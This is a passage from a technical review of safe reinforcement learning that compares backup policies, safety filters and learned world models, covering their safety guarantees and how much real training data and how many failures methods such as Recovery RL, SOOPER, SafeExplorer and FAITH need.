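Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same principle to train a backup policy without any failures. Their method, RLBUS, starts with several hand-designed backup policies, each with its own small invariant set, and adds a neural network as another. Near one of the invariant sets, control passes smoothly from the network to the hand-designed policy for that set. At every step, RLBUS simulates all the backup policies and keeps the agent where at least one of them would succeed. The safety theorem holds however poor the network is, because a useless network leaves the region protected by the hand-designed policies unchanged.

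The network also trains on the simulated routes. Every state and action on a route receives the same reward, roughly the smallest safety margin along that route. The backup policy therefore learns from branches that start at states the agent actually visits, as in the imagination-based methods, but here the model is exact.

Rabiee and Safari tested RLBUS on an inverted pendulum with two state variables. The best position for the task was 0.8 radians from upright, outside the region that two hand-designed policies could protect. After 100 episodes, the learned backup policy had extended the region to include that position. The task policy then received more reward than it did with the hand-designed policies alone, and neither version had a violation.

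With a learned model, the induction can fail at the simulated check. If the model overestimates how well the brakes work, the check can pass even when the real car is already certain to crash.

### A penalty large enough to rule out failure

Thomas and colleagues proved an early safety result for learned models. They train a single policy to both earn reward and avoid failure, so the question of whether a backup policy is safe does not arise. After a failure, the agent receives a reward of $-C$ at every later step, and they derive how large $C$ must be.

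The derivation assumes deterministic dynamics and a limit $H$ on how long failure can take: from any doomed state, the agent fails within $H$ steps whatever it does. Rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An action that leads to a doomed state can then earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps, followed by $-C$ forever. An action that leads to a recoverable state allows the agent to earn at least $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action is always worth more if

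$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards from 0 to 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and $H = 10$, the penalty $C$ must exceed 0.106. Such a small penalty is enough because it applies at every step after the failure, which adds up to 10.6 at the moment of failure. Discounted back over ten steps, that is 9.6, which cancels the most reward the agent could have collected before failing.

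The required penalty $C$ grows quickly as the maximum time to failure increases. At speeds up to 10 m/s, the test car can stop within 2 seconds, so any doomed state leads to a crash within 20 steps and $C$ must exceed 0.22. If failure could take 500 steps, $C$ would have to exceed 151.

For a learned model, Thomas and colleagues replace the single predicted next state with a set $\hat{T}(s,a)$ of possible ones. They call the model calibrated if the true next state is always in the set. The policy then learns from the worst case:

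$$Q(s,a) = \tilde{r}(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat{T}(s,a)} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $\tilde{r}$ is the reward including the penalty. If the model is calibrated, this $Q$ is never higher than the true value. Then, by the theorem, if any action in a state has a value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with the highest value is safe. With rewards from 0 to 1, this threshold is zero.

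Suppose the model allows for any braking strength between 4 and 6 m/s². At 13 metres from the wall, the car can stop even with the weakest brakes, which need 12.5 metres, so the theorem applies. At 11 metres the theorem gives no guarantee, although the real car could still stop. Far from the data, a calibrated model must allow for so many next states that the theorem may rarely apply.

The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested does not quite follow the theorem. It uses several neural networks, whose predictions may all miss the true next state, and it learns from their average because learning from the worst case proved too cautious and hindered exploration. The experiments used four simulated robots, including a hopper and a humanoid. All four had to move forward, three without falling and one without touching the ground with its head. Compared with several model-free safety methods,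 including a version of Recovery RL, the algorithm earned similar or better returns with a fraction of the safety violations. A larger fixed penalty reduced the remaining violations but slowed learning.

### Gaussian processes with a supplied backup

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends Bastani's method to dynamics with random noise and points out that it is generally impossible to guarantee safety with certainty under such noise. A guarantee can then only limit the probability of failure.

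Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) derive such a limit for a learned model in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. Their model, a Gaussian process, predicts a normal distribution over the next state that is narrow near recorded data and wide elsewhere. The backup policy is a linear controller, whose action depends on how far each state variable is from a resting point. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that this controller and its invariant set are available in advance.

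Before each action, the filter predicts the states that would follow from the task policy's action and then $N$ steps of the backup policy. It surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain the real state except with a small probability $\epsilon_t$. The filter allows the action only if every ellipsoid avoids the failure set and the last one lies entirely inside the invariant set.

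For the car, a predicted stop half a metre from the wall is safe only if the prediction is certain enough. With the paper's default setting, an ellipsoid extends 3.82 standard deviations in each direction. If the standard deviation of the stopping position is 0.1 metres, the car could stop 0.38 metres closer than predicted, which is still short of the wall. If it is 0.2 metres, that distance grows to 0.76 metres, enough to reach the wall, so the filter brakes now.

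As in Bastani's proof, a failed check leaves the agent with a route that the previous check approved. The difference is that each approval may now be wrong with probability $\epsilon_t$. Over $T$ steps these risks add up to at most

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T} \epsilon_t$$

A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step adds up to about 2 percent over 200 steps and 10 percent over 1,000. These figures match the bounds printed with the results, although the caption gives the risk as 1 in 100,000. For a run of unlimited length, the permitted risk per step must keep shrinking so that its sum over all steps stays finite.

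The bound requires a calibrated Gaussian process, which here means that its error stays within a known multiple of its predicted uncertainty with high probability. It also requires the predictions to stay close to normally distributed over many steps. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this second requirement and found that it broadly held, but in the obstacle-avoidance tasks all the predictions for 12 to 20 steps ahead failed a test for skewness.

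The size of the ellipsoids is another weak point. The paper calculates it from the normal distribution of a single variable, which is correct for a single limit such as the maximum tilt of a pole. But with four state variables, as in the cart-pole task, an ellipsoid of 3.82 standard deviations contains only about 99.4 percent of the probability, not 99.99 percent. Each check also relies on many ellipsoids at once. For both reasons, the true bound may be weaker than the stated one.

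The alternative to ellipsoids is to simulate many random outcomes and count the failures. Each check would need about 46,000 simulations without a failure to show with 99 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. The ellipsoids avoid this sampling but are still slow. In a timing test on cart-pole with a 20-step look-ahead, choosing an action took 1.7 seconds with the ellipsoids and 36 seconds with 5,000 samples.

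In all ten simulated tasks, the agent had no violations at the end of training. In seven of them, its return was the highest, or tied for highest, among the methods without violations. The table shows two tasks where the results differ more. The shields of Bastani and of Banerjee and colleagues had access to the exact dynamics and faced no disturbances, so their conditions were easier.

| Method | Cart-pole with a speed target: return | Safe | Mountain car: return | Safe |
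|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process shield | 31 | 100% | 91 | 100% |
| Bastani's shield | 43 | 100% | 85 | 100% |
| Banerjee and colleagues' shield | 65 | 100% | 81 | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian (model-free) | 171 | 81% | 73 | 88% |

Violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process was calibrated, and the theorem does not cover that period. Such violations could destroy a physical machine.

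The result on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, shows how much depends on the backup policy. The filter intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action, and the agent earned exactly the 1,000 points it gets for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that such systems may need richer or learned backup controllers that work over larger regions.

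The backup controllers were also derived from the simulator's own dynamics, which the Gaussian process had to learn from data. The experiments therefore show that a filter can work with a learned model if someone has already designed a backup. Goodall and Belardinelli list removing this requirement as future work.

### SOOPER and the cost of the backup

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that requires no invariant set. SOOPER starts with a complete backup policy that may do the task badly but already satisfies the safety constraint, which is that the expected discounted sum of costs must stay within a budget $d$.

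SOOPER learns a model and estimates what it would cost to take the proposed action and leave everything afterwards to the backup policy:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a step and $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty about it. The second term makes the estimate pessimistic, just as MOPO lowers imagined rewards. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the estimate is at least as high as the backup policy's cost in any model that fits the data.

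At each step, SOOPER adds this estimate to the cost already incurred in the episode, $c_{<t}$. The task policy may act if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The backup policy takes over if the predicted cost of the proposed action, plus a margin for the model's uncertainty, would exceed the budget. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05. At the start of an episode, the model predicts a discounted crash probability of 0.01 after the proposed action, and uncertainty adds 0.02. The total of 0.03 is within the budget, so the action is allowed. On an unfamiliar surface, uncertainty might add 0.06 instead. The total would then be 0.07, and the backup policy would take over even though the predicted risk of a crash is the same.

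Under the first theorem, SOOPER satisfies the constraint in every training episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem assumes a calibrated model, normally distributed noise, sufficiently smooth dynamics and a safe backup policy. The model must also be very precise. With a maximum cost of 1, a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables and a noise level of 0.1, the formula for $\lambda$ gives at least 2,970 if the calibration multiplier is 1 or more. An uncertainty of only 0.0001 in one step would then add about 0.3 to the estimated cost, six times the budget in the example.

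A discounted budget also permits more failures than it may seem to. At a discount factor of 0.99, a crash after 300 steps counts as only 0.049, so an agent taking ten steps a second could crash 30 seconds into every episode and still satisfy a budget of 0.05. Goodall and Belardinelli's bound is stricter in this respect because it limits the probability of any failure during the run. Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability constraints on particular states to future work.

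### Imagined episodes that end at the takeover

SOOPER trains the task policy on imagined episodes in the learned model. An episode ends when the backup policy would take over, and the task policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the backup policy would earn from there. If the backup policy would earn 20 points and a safe alternative would earn 50, the task policy learns to prefer the alternative. If no safe alternative is better, the takeover brings no extra penalty. This builds the safety constraint into the imagined environment, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the task policy.

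The task policy also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. It therefore seeks out these states for as long as the filter allows, although uncertainty also makes the backup policy take over sooner. This resembles the division of labour in RECON, where an explorer seeks uncertain but recoverable states. As data accumulate, the estimated cost falls and the task policy can go further before a takeover, while the backup policy stays the same.

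The second theorem concerns regret, the gap between the reward SOOPER earns in an episode and the reward of the best safe policy. Summed over $N$ episodes, the gap is at most of the order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would only double this limit on the total gap, so the limit on the average gap per episode would halve. Some earlier methods with guarantees first explored without regard to reward, and could perform arbitrarily badly during that phase.

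In practice, SOOPER uses an ensemble of neural networks and treats their disagreement as uncertainty, so nobody can verify that the model is calibrated as the theorem requires. Wendl and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks in which the backup policy had trained under slightly wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout training in all five and performed at least as well as any other method that also stayed within it. They estimated costs by averaging over 128 episodes, so individual episodes may have exceeded the budget. SOOPER also satisfied the constraint on a cart-pole task with camera images.

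In one experiment, Wendl and colleagues recorded 2 million transitions from a simulated navigation task and used them to train a cautious backup policy in imagination, with MOPO and a cost constraint. With this backup, SOOPER stayed within the budget and outperformed the other methods.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. It involved 60 decisions a second, with delays in both the controls and the measurements. The backup policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the backup policy's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout training. This is good evidence that the switching rule can work outside simulation. Wendl and colleagues also extended the experiment to a backup policy trained offline on data from the real car.

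### Which guarantees cover a learned backup?

The theorems differ in what they require of the backup policy:

| Result | Dynamics | Backup policy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani | known exactly | can be learned outside a known invariant set | no failures |
| Rabiee and Safari | known exactly | one learned, others designed by hand with invariant sets | no failures |
| Thomas and colleagues | learned, calibrated | none | safe action wherever the worst-case value is high enough |
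| Goodall and Belardinelli | learned, calibrated | supplied with its invariant set | limited probability of failure |
| Wendl and colleagues | learned, calibrated | supplied and assumed safe | limited expected discounted cost |

The theorems cover a learned backup policy when the dynamics are exact, but with a learned model, both results that use a separate backup policy assume that it is safe. Goodall and Belardinelli assume less, because they need the policy to be safe only inside the invariant set. Outside the set, the filter checks the backup policy's route before each action, so their argument for adding up the risks would also allow a learned recovery policy there, as in Bastani's method. The difficulty is computational, because the formulas for the ellipsoids rely on a linear controller and a neural network would require sampling.

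SOOPER's assumption covers the whole backup policy, but it has some basis. Wendl and colleagues require the policy to satisfy the constraint in every model that fits the initial knowledge of the system. Such a policy is safe in reality if the real dynamics are among those models. Offline training with MOPO is meant to produce one but does not guarantee it, because MOPO's bound holds only if the estimated uncertainty is at least as large as the real error. The evidence that this backup policy was safe is therefore experimental.

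The same is true of most methods that learn the backup policy or filter in imagination. The evidence for the safety of Dyna-SAuR and the latent safety filters comes from counting failures in experiments. UNISafe's statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions. Goodall and Belardinelli write that shielding with learned world models, including their own 2023 method, has some theory behind it but often lacks strict guarantees.

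One reason for the gap is that a backup policy trained in a model may have learned to exploit the model's errors, and a check in the same model would repeat those errors. The linear controllers in the Gaussian process experiments could not have learned to exploit such errors, because they were never trained in the model used to check them.

A guarantee can rest on labelled outcomes instead of the model. Mootz and colleagues prove one for a filter whose backup policy has an invariant set, in a system without randomness. They collect actions that were proposed in recoverable states but would leave the backup policy unable to recover. They then set the filter's threshold to let through at most a share $\delta$ of these dangerous actions. If a new dangerous action comes from the same distribution, the filter lets it through with probability at most $\delta$, however poor the learned representation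 is.

The labels reflect what the backup policy actually achieves, so this approach could also certify a backup policy trained in imagination, provided that policy has an invariant set. It needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ labelled dangerous actions, which is 49 for a risk of 2 percent and 9,999 for 1 in 10,000. A 2 percent risk is too high if dangerous proposals are common, because the chance that at least one of 100 independent dangerous proposals gets through is 87 percent. Mootz and colleagues could obtain their labels in a simulator, but on a physical machine each label would require a real failure or an exact simulation of one.

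## Does it need fewer real interactions than model-free training?

The usual argument for training a backup policy in a learned model is that imagined steps near failure are safe, unlike real ones. Whether the model saves anything depends on what is counted, which differs between experiments.

### Steps, failures, old data and computation

Researchers call a method sample-efficient if it learns from little data. For a backup policy, at least four quantities matter:

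- the real steps taken during training
- the real failures during those steps
- the data collected beforehand, including any failures in it
- the computation needed for training and for each decision at run time

A method can cause fewer failures but use more real steps. Suppose one team trains the test car by driving it for 10 hours and crashes 40 times. Another team records 100 hours of driving without a crash, trains in a model and then crashes once. The second team has 39 fewer crashes but uses ten times as many real steps. Ignoring computation, the second approach is better if avoiding a crash is worth more than about 2.3 hours of driving.

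Off-policy methods such as Q-learning also get more out of each real step, without a model, by storing real transitions and reusing them for many updates, which is known as replay. On-policy methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) use each batch for a few updates and then discard it. A fair test of imagined experience would therefore compare it with replay. A model can add something to replay only where it correctly predicts the result of an action that nobody took in that situation.

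### Recovery RL with and without a model

The most direct comparison comes from Thananjeyan and colleagues, who built two versions of the backup policy into Recovery RL. In the model-free version, a network outputs an action and learns from stored real transitions to choose actions with a low estimated probability of failure. The model-based version fits a model to the same data and plans whenever the backup policy takes over. It looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest sum

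$$\sum_{i=0}^{H} Q_{\text{fail}}(\hat{s}_{t+i}, a_{t+i})$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+i}$ is the state that the model predicts $i$ steps ahead and $H$ is 5 to 15 steps. For tasks without images, the planner tries 400 sequences, keeps the best 40, draws new ones similar to them and repeats this for five rounds. The robot carries out the first action of the plan and then plans again.

The researchers used six simulated tasks with 10 runs each. In three of them, the agent is a point that moves around obstacles and observes its position. In the fourth, the agent observes a maze only through images. The last two require a gripper to lift a red block without tipping any block by 15 degrees or more, and in one of these tasks a second arm also moves through the workspace. The score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each to avoid division by zero.

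In the four navigation tasks, the model-based and model-free versions did similarly well, and both clearly beat five earlier methods that train a single policy for reward and safety. In the block tasks, the model-based version did clearly better than every other method, and much better than the model-free version. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the safety critic. This is plausible because the planner adds up the critic's estimates over several predicted steps, so one wrong estimate matters less.

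Both versions started from recorded failures. For navigation, the researchers steered the agent into the nearest obstacle, and for the block tasks they moved the gripper towards the red block and added noise when it was close. The table also shows what share of the later violations happened while the backup policy was in control:

| Task | Recorded transitions | With a violation | Backup in control, model-free | Backup in control, model-based |
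|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% | 58% |
| Blocks | 20,000 | 363 | 95% | 98% |
| Blocks and moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% | 27% |

In the simpler block task, the filter detected the danger before almost every violation, but the backup policy either took over too late or could not prevent the violation. With the moving arm, 73 percent of the model-based version's violations happened before any takeover, so a better backup policy could not have prevented them unless the critic had detected the danger sooner. The same was true in a test on a real surgical robot, which had to avoid obstacles using camera images. That test used only the model-free version, and every violation happened while the task policy was in control.

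In the simpler block task, Recovery RL did much worse without pretraining on the recorded data. Turning off later updates to the critic and backup policy hurt performance less. With 1,000 recorded transitions, Recovery RL did nearly as well as with 20,000, and it got worse only with fewer than 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 transitions would contain about 18 violations.

In this task, the agent also needed Recovery RL's relabelling, which stores the proposed action with the result of the executed action. Without it, the agent rarely succeeded.

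### What the comparison leaves open

Recovery RL's model-based version uses the model only to plan at run time, and the safety critic learns from real transitions in both versions, so the paper does not test training on imagined transitions. The result shows that a model can help choose an escape, but not that a backup policy could learn to make the same choice from imagined transitions. Both versions also received the same recorded data, so the experiment compares their violations and successes but does not measure how many fewer real steps are needed with a model.

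The safety critic's settings are another problem, because they determine how early the filter intervenes. In the simpler block task, the model-free version used a discount factor of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.25. A failure that is certain to happen in $n$ steps has a value of $\gamma^n$, so an accurate critic would trigger a takeover 4 steps before the failure. The model-based version used 0.85 and 0.35, which gives 6 steps. In the task with the moving arm, the takeover would come 6 steps before failure for the model-free version and 8 for the model-based one.

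Both versions used identical settings in the three navigation tasks without images. The model-based version therefore had a clear advantage only in tasks where its filter was also set to intervene earlier. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the settings, so the model-free version may not have benefited from an earlier trigger. They also found that the model-based version worked well over a range of thresholds when the discount factor stayed the same. Still, the experiment cannot separate the effect of planning from that of the extra two steps.

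### The price of a model-free backup policy

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) provides a model-free baseline for judging how much a model could save. It reports the falls from training backup policies for three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a plane; Ant, which has four legs; and the Go1, a commercial robot dog. Each policy learned to bring its robot back to a stable upright position from random starting poses, using soft actor-critic, a model-free method with replay.

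The paper is mainly about training the task policy alongside a backup policy that is already trained. PPO assumes that the task policy chose every action in its data, which is false whenever the backup policy takes over. SafeExplorer therefore updates the task policy only on steps where that policy chose the action. It also trains the task policy to imitate the backup policy's actions, but only from successful rescues.

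With a backup policy already available, this cut falls by a factor of 21 to 255 compared with ordinary PPO. The paper also gives the factors when the falls from training the backup policy count:

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to train the backup policy | 5 million | 3 million | 10 million |
| The same in hours on a real robot | 69 | 42 | 28 |
| Falls while training the backup policy | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
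| Falls while training the task policy behind it | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Falls with PPO and no backup policy | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Reduction, backup training not counted | 255× | 43× | 21× |
| Reduction, backup training counted | 21.3× | 2.0× | 2.8× |

The falls in the third row stop at the versions the researchers actually used, which they saved after 4, 2 and 5 million steps.

On Ant and Go1, most of the falls moved from training the task policy to training the backup policy. The cost is easier to justify if several tasks share one backup policy. With $n$ tasks, the reduction is

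$$\frac{F_{\text{PPO}}}{F_{\text{task}} + F_{\text{backup}}/n}$$

where each $F$ is a number of falls. For Ant, ten tasks with similar numbers of falls would raise it from 2.0 to about 14.

Methods without a backup policy can have fewer falls in total, counting those of both SafeExplorer and its backup policy. On Ant, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected number of falls during training, fell 838 times. SafeExplorer and its backup policy together fell 18,589 times, although SafeExplorer earned more than twice the reward. On Go1, SafeExplorer and its backup policy fell 6,299 times, compared with 37,364 for CPO and 12,859 for PPO-Lagrangian.

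Training the backup policy for a shorter time is risky. In replayed takeovers, the Ant backup policy succeeded only 70 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 97 to 100 percent for the other two robots. On another simulated walker, Daneshmand and colleagues found that inadequate backup policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone and ruined task learning.

These figures show how many real falls a learned model might save, but not that it would need fewer real steps. Dyna-SAuR's model needed 4 million initial steps for its two-legged walker, within the range of 3 to 10 million steps here. The robots and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the model-based method has no obvious advantage in real steps. On CartPole, 30,000 steps were enough, but there is no comparable count for a model-free backup policy.

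### Reusing real transitions without a model

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a worst-margin safety critic, a backup policy and a filter using only replay from a large memory of real transitions. The memory keeps old failures and near misses, so the critic can keep learning from them after the task policy has learned to avoid them.

The critic $Q_{\text{harm}}$ predicts the worst future violation, with positive values meaning that one will occur. The backup policy learns to choose the action with the lowest predicted harm, which the critic needs for its own updates. The filter is a third network, which corrects the proposed action. It learns by minimising

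$$\|a_{\text{executed}} - a_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 + \lambda \max\{0,\ Q_{\text{harm}}(s, a_{\text{executed}}) + \delta\}$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin. The weight $\lambda$ grows during training, so that avoiding harm comes to matter more than staying close to the proposal. If every action leads to a violation, the second term steers the filter towards the least harmful one. In use, the agent therefore needs only the task policy and the filter.

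During training, FAITH also deliberately gives the backup policy control at times, so that the memory includes real outcomes of that policy's actions, which would otherwise be missing. These transitions train the critic, the backup policy and the filter, but not the task policy. Collecting them takes extra real steps, some of them possibly dangerous.

In a simple task where an object has to stay within a fixed interval, replacing this practice with ordinary filtered driving lowered the share of safe episodes from 100 to 84 percent on average, with a large spread over the three runs. In a simulated car task, the share fell from 100 to 97.7 percent. A model could supply this practice without real steps, and the drops indicate how much that might help.

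Replay can also work for robots with complicated bodies. FAITH controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to keep every part of its body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. The robot stayed safe in 99.95 percent of 4,096 walking episodes, compared with 80.37 percent without a filter, and kept 97 percent of the unfiltered reward. When it was pushed at the start, it stayed safe in 85.45 percent of episodes, compared with 21.53 percent without a filter. It often avoided the protected area by deliberately falling away from it, which lowered its reward. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the controller on a real humanoid but did not collect safety statistics there.

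Dyna-SAuR's hardest test had six actions, and its model required dense data on all of them. FAITH's results cast doubt on whether learning a filter in many dimensions requires a model. But they give little evidence on whether a model reduces the number of real steps needed, because FAITH reports neither the number of steps nor the failures during training and includes no model-based method for comparison. All training took place in simulators, where steps are easy to collect.

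### A benchmark with world models

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) compared model-based and model-free methods after 5 million real steps each. The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The robots include a simple point, a car, and the four-legged Ant and Doggo.

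SPOWL learns a policy for reward and safety and also plans three steps ahead in a world model. It carries out the planned action only if, according to the learned value functions, it is at least as good as the policy's action for both reward and safety. The policy is thus a fallback from poor plans, but it also performs the task, so it isn't a separate backup policy.

SafeDreamer, an earlier safe version of the Dreamer world-model agent, also combines planning with a policy trained on imagined episodes. TD-MPC2 uses the same type of world model as SPOWL but does not account for safety. The other three methods in the table are model-free. Each cell gives the reward and then the safety cost of an episode after training, for the easier goal-reaching task.

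| Method | Point | Car | Doggo | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | 26.9 / 1.5 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 38.9 / 2.0 |
| SafeDreamer | 12.0 / 10.3 | 6.6 / 0 | 1.1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |
| TD-MPC2 (no safety) | 27.5 / 52.3 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 61.0 / 70.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14.5 / 19.7 | 18.4 / 30.5 | 0 / 21.8 | 5.1 / 23.6 |
| CPO | 19.2 / 31.0 | 21.6 / 25.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CVPO (with replay) | 15.3 / 22.9 | 20.2 / 34.8 | 0 / 0 | 4.3 / 41.5 |

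SafeDreamer reached a cost of zero in four of the seven tasks tested, including a harder one for the point robot. But it earned little reward in those tasks, and an agent can also reach zero cost by hardly moving. In the figures Latyshev and colleagues report, every model-free method earned a reward of 0 with Doggo and at most 5.1 with Ant. This contradicts their statement that model-free methods learned both tasks while SafeDreamer did not. SafeDreamer's result with Ant is partly technical, because the program needs episodes of more than 16 steps and some of Ant's end sooner.

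SPOWL is the only method in the table that combined high reward with low cost throughout. Its advantage was smaller during training, when a real machine would be damaged. With the point robot, it incurred a cost of 13 per 1,000 steps, which still adds up to about 66,500 over 5 million steps. The model-free methods, including a stricter version of PPO-Lagrangian that the table leaves out, incurred 22 to 36 per 1,000 steps. With Doggo, SPOWL's 29 per 1,000 steps was within the model-free range of 22 to 38, although the model-free agents had learned nothing useful. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that safety violations can be a problem early in training.

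They also compared planning with the policy alone. Planning helped in the simple point-robot task and when the robot had to push a box, because it could predict the consequences of a badly placed box. With Doggo, whose body is harder to predict, the policy alone learned faster. The benefit in the pushing task fits Recovery RL's results, where planning helped in the tasks with movable blocks.

### Does the saving come from the model?

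Many of the model-free baselines are on-policy. Dyna-SAuR's two safe competitors, PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL, both use PPO and therefore discard most of their data quickly. Dyna-SAuR could have beaten them by reusing data, even if imagined transitions didn't help. In the benchmark above, CVPO uses replay, and in a button-pressing task it matched SPOWL's reward after the same number of steps but incurred ten times the safety cost. Thomas and colleagues provide a better test because they also compared their model-based method with a version of Recovery RL, which uses replay. Their method had far fewer violations, but it trained a single policy for both reward and safety rather than a separate backup policy.

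Adapting a method can also weaken it. Daneshmand and colleagues applied Recovery RL's relabelling to PPO, and the resulting agent fell 51,987 times on Ant, more than with PPO alone. They point out that relabelling suits the original off-policy learning but biases PPO's updates. Their version also dropped the learned safety critic, so its failure is not evidence against Recovery RL.

Dyna-SAuR's failure counts exclude any failures during the collection of its initial data. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* collected these data with a hand-designed balancing controller for CartPole and a partly trained controller for the walker. To cover more actions, the researchers added noise and replaced every second action with a random one. They did not use the controllers in later training, but a user without any recordings would need something similar.

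Recovery RL's count is incomplete in the same way. It reportedly had no violations in one navigation task, but it started with 778 recorded transitions that included a violation. The comparison with other methods that used a safety critic was still fair, because they received the same recordings. SOOPER stayed within its cost budget in every simulated task, but it also started with an already trained backup policy.

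Tuning can change results by as much as the reported differences between methods. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method for each task, whereas Daneshmand and colleagues used default settings for their main comparison and tuned the adapted methods separately. On HalfCheetah, doubling the size of the region in which the task policy may act cut the adapted Recovery RL's falls from 2,852 to 1,557 and more than doubled its reward. Chance also matters, since the same default settings averaged 1,298 falls in the main comparison and 2,852 in the tuning test, with ten runs each. SafeDreamer may have been at a disadvantage because Latyshev and colleagues gave it sensor readings, while its developers had tested it on images.

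A reduction in failures may come from the filter rather than the model. TD-MPC2 learned quickly but had the highest safety cost during training of any method in all seven tasks, and SPOWL cut this cost by more than half with the same type of model. In the Dyna-SAuR experiments, the unfiltered model-based agent had at least a hundred times as many failures as Dyna-SAuR. In both cases, a model alone produced good task performance, but the safety mechanism was needed to prevent failures.

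The filter might work as well if it were learned without a model. DH-RL, which learns its filter in a simulator, had far more failures than Dyna-SAuR, but it also uses a different learning algorithm and the older encoding of the half-space. Much of the gap could come from the encoding, since Dyna-SAuR also did not learn a reliable CartPole filter when it used the older one.

Computation does not explain Dyna-SAuR's advantage in any simple way. Its training runs took about 8 hours on CartPole and 24 on the walker, compared with 3 and 26 for PPO-Lagrangian and 7 and 10 for DH-RL. At run time, planning can be much slower than using a trained network. In FAITH, searching through 1,025 possible actions took 18 times as long as running the filter network and was no safer. A backup policy trained in imagination would have the same speed advantage over Recovery RL's planner.

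### The missing comparison

The table lists what each study isolates and what else differs between the methods it compares:

| Study | Comparison | Isolates | Remaining difference or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | backup with and without a model | planning during a takeover | earlier trigger in the block tasks |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | ways of training behind the same backup | use of the steps that the backup controls | no model in any version |
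| Zhang and colleagues | replay with and without practice by the backup | real data on the backup's actions | no model, steps not reported |
| Latyshev and colleagues | SPOWL and TD-MPC2 | roughly, the safety mechanism | policy training and planning |
| *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* | model-based learning with and without a filter | roughly, the filter | learning algorithm |
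| *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* | filter learned in a model or a simulator | no single factor | algorithm, encoding and use of data |

None of these studies trains the same backup policy once on replayed real transitions and once on imagined ones. Recovery RL would need only one more version to make this comparison. It already has a backup policy trained on replayed transitions and a planner that uses a learned model, so the third version would train the same network as the first, but on the model's predictions. All three versions would need the same discount factor, threshold and recordings, and the two trained backup policies should get the same number of updates.

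The researchers could then vary the number of recorded transitions from a few hundred to 20,000, counting every failure in the recordings. For each amount, they would start the agent in the same set of recoverable states near failure and measure how often each backup policy rescues it. If imagined training reached a given rescue rate with 1,000 transitions and replay needed 5,000, using the model would have saved 4,000 real steps.
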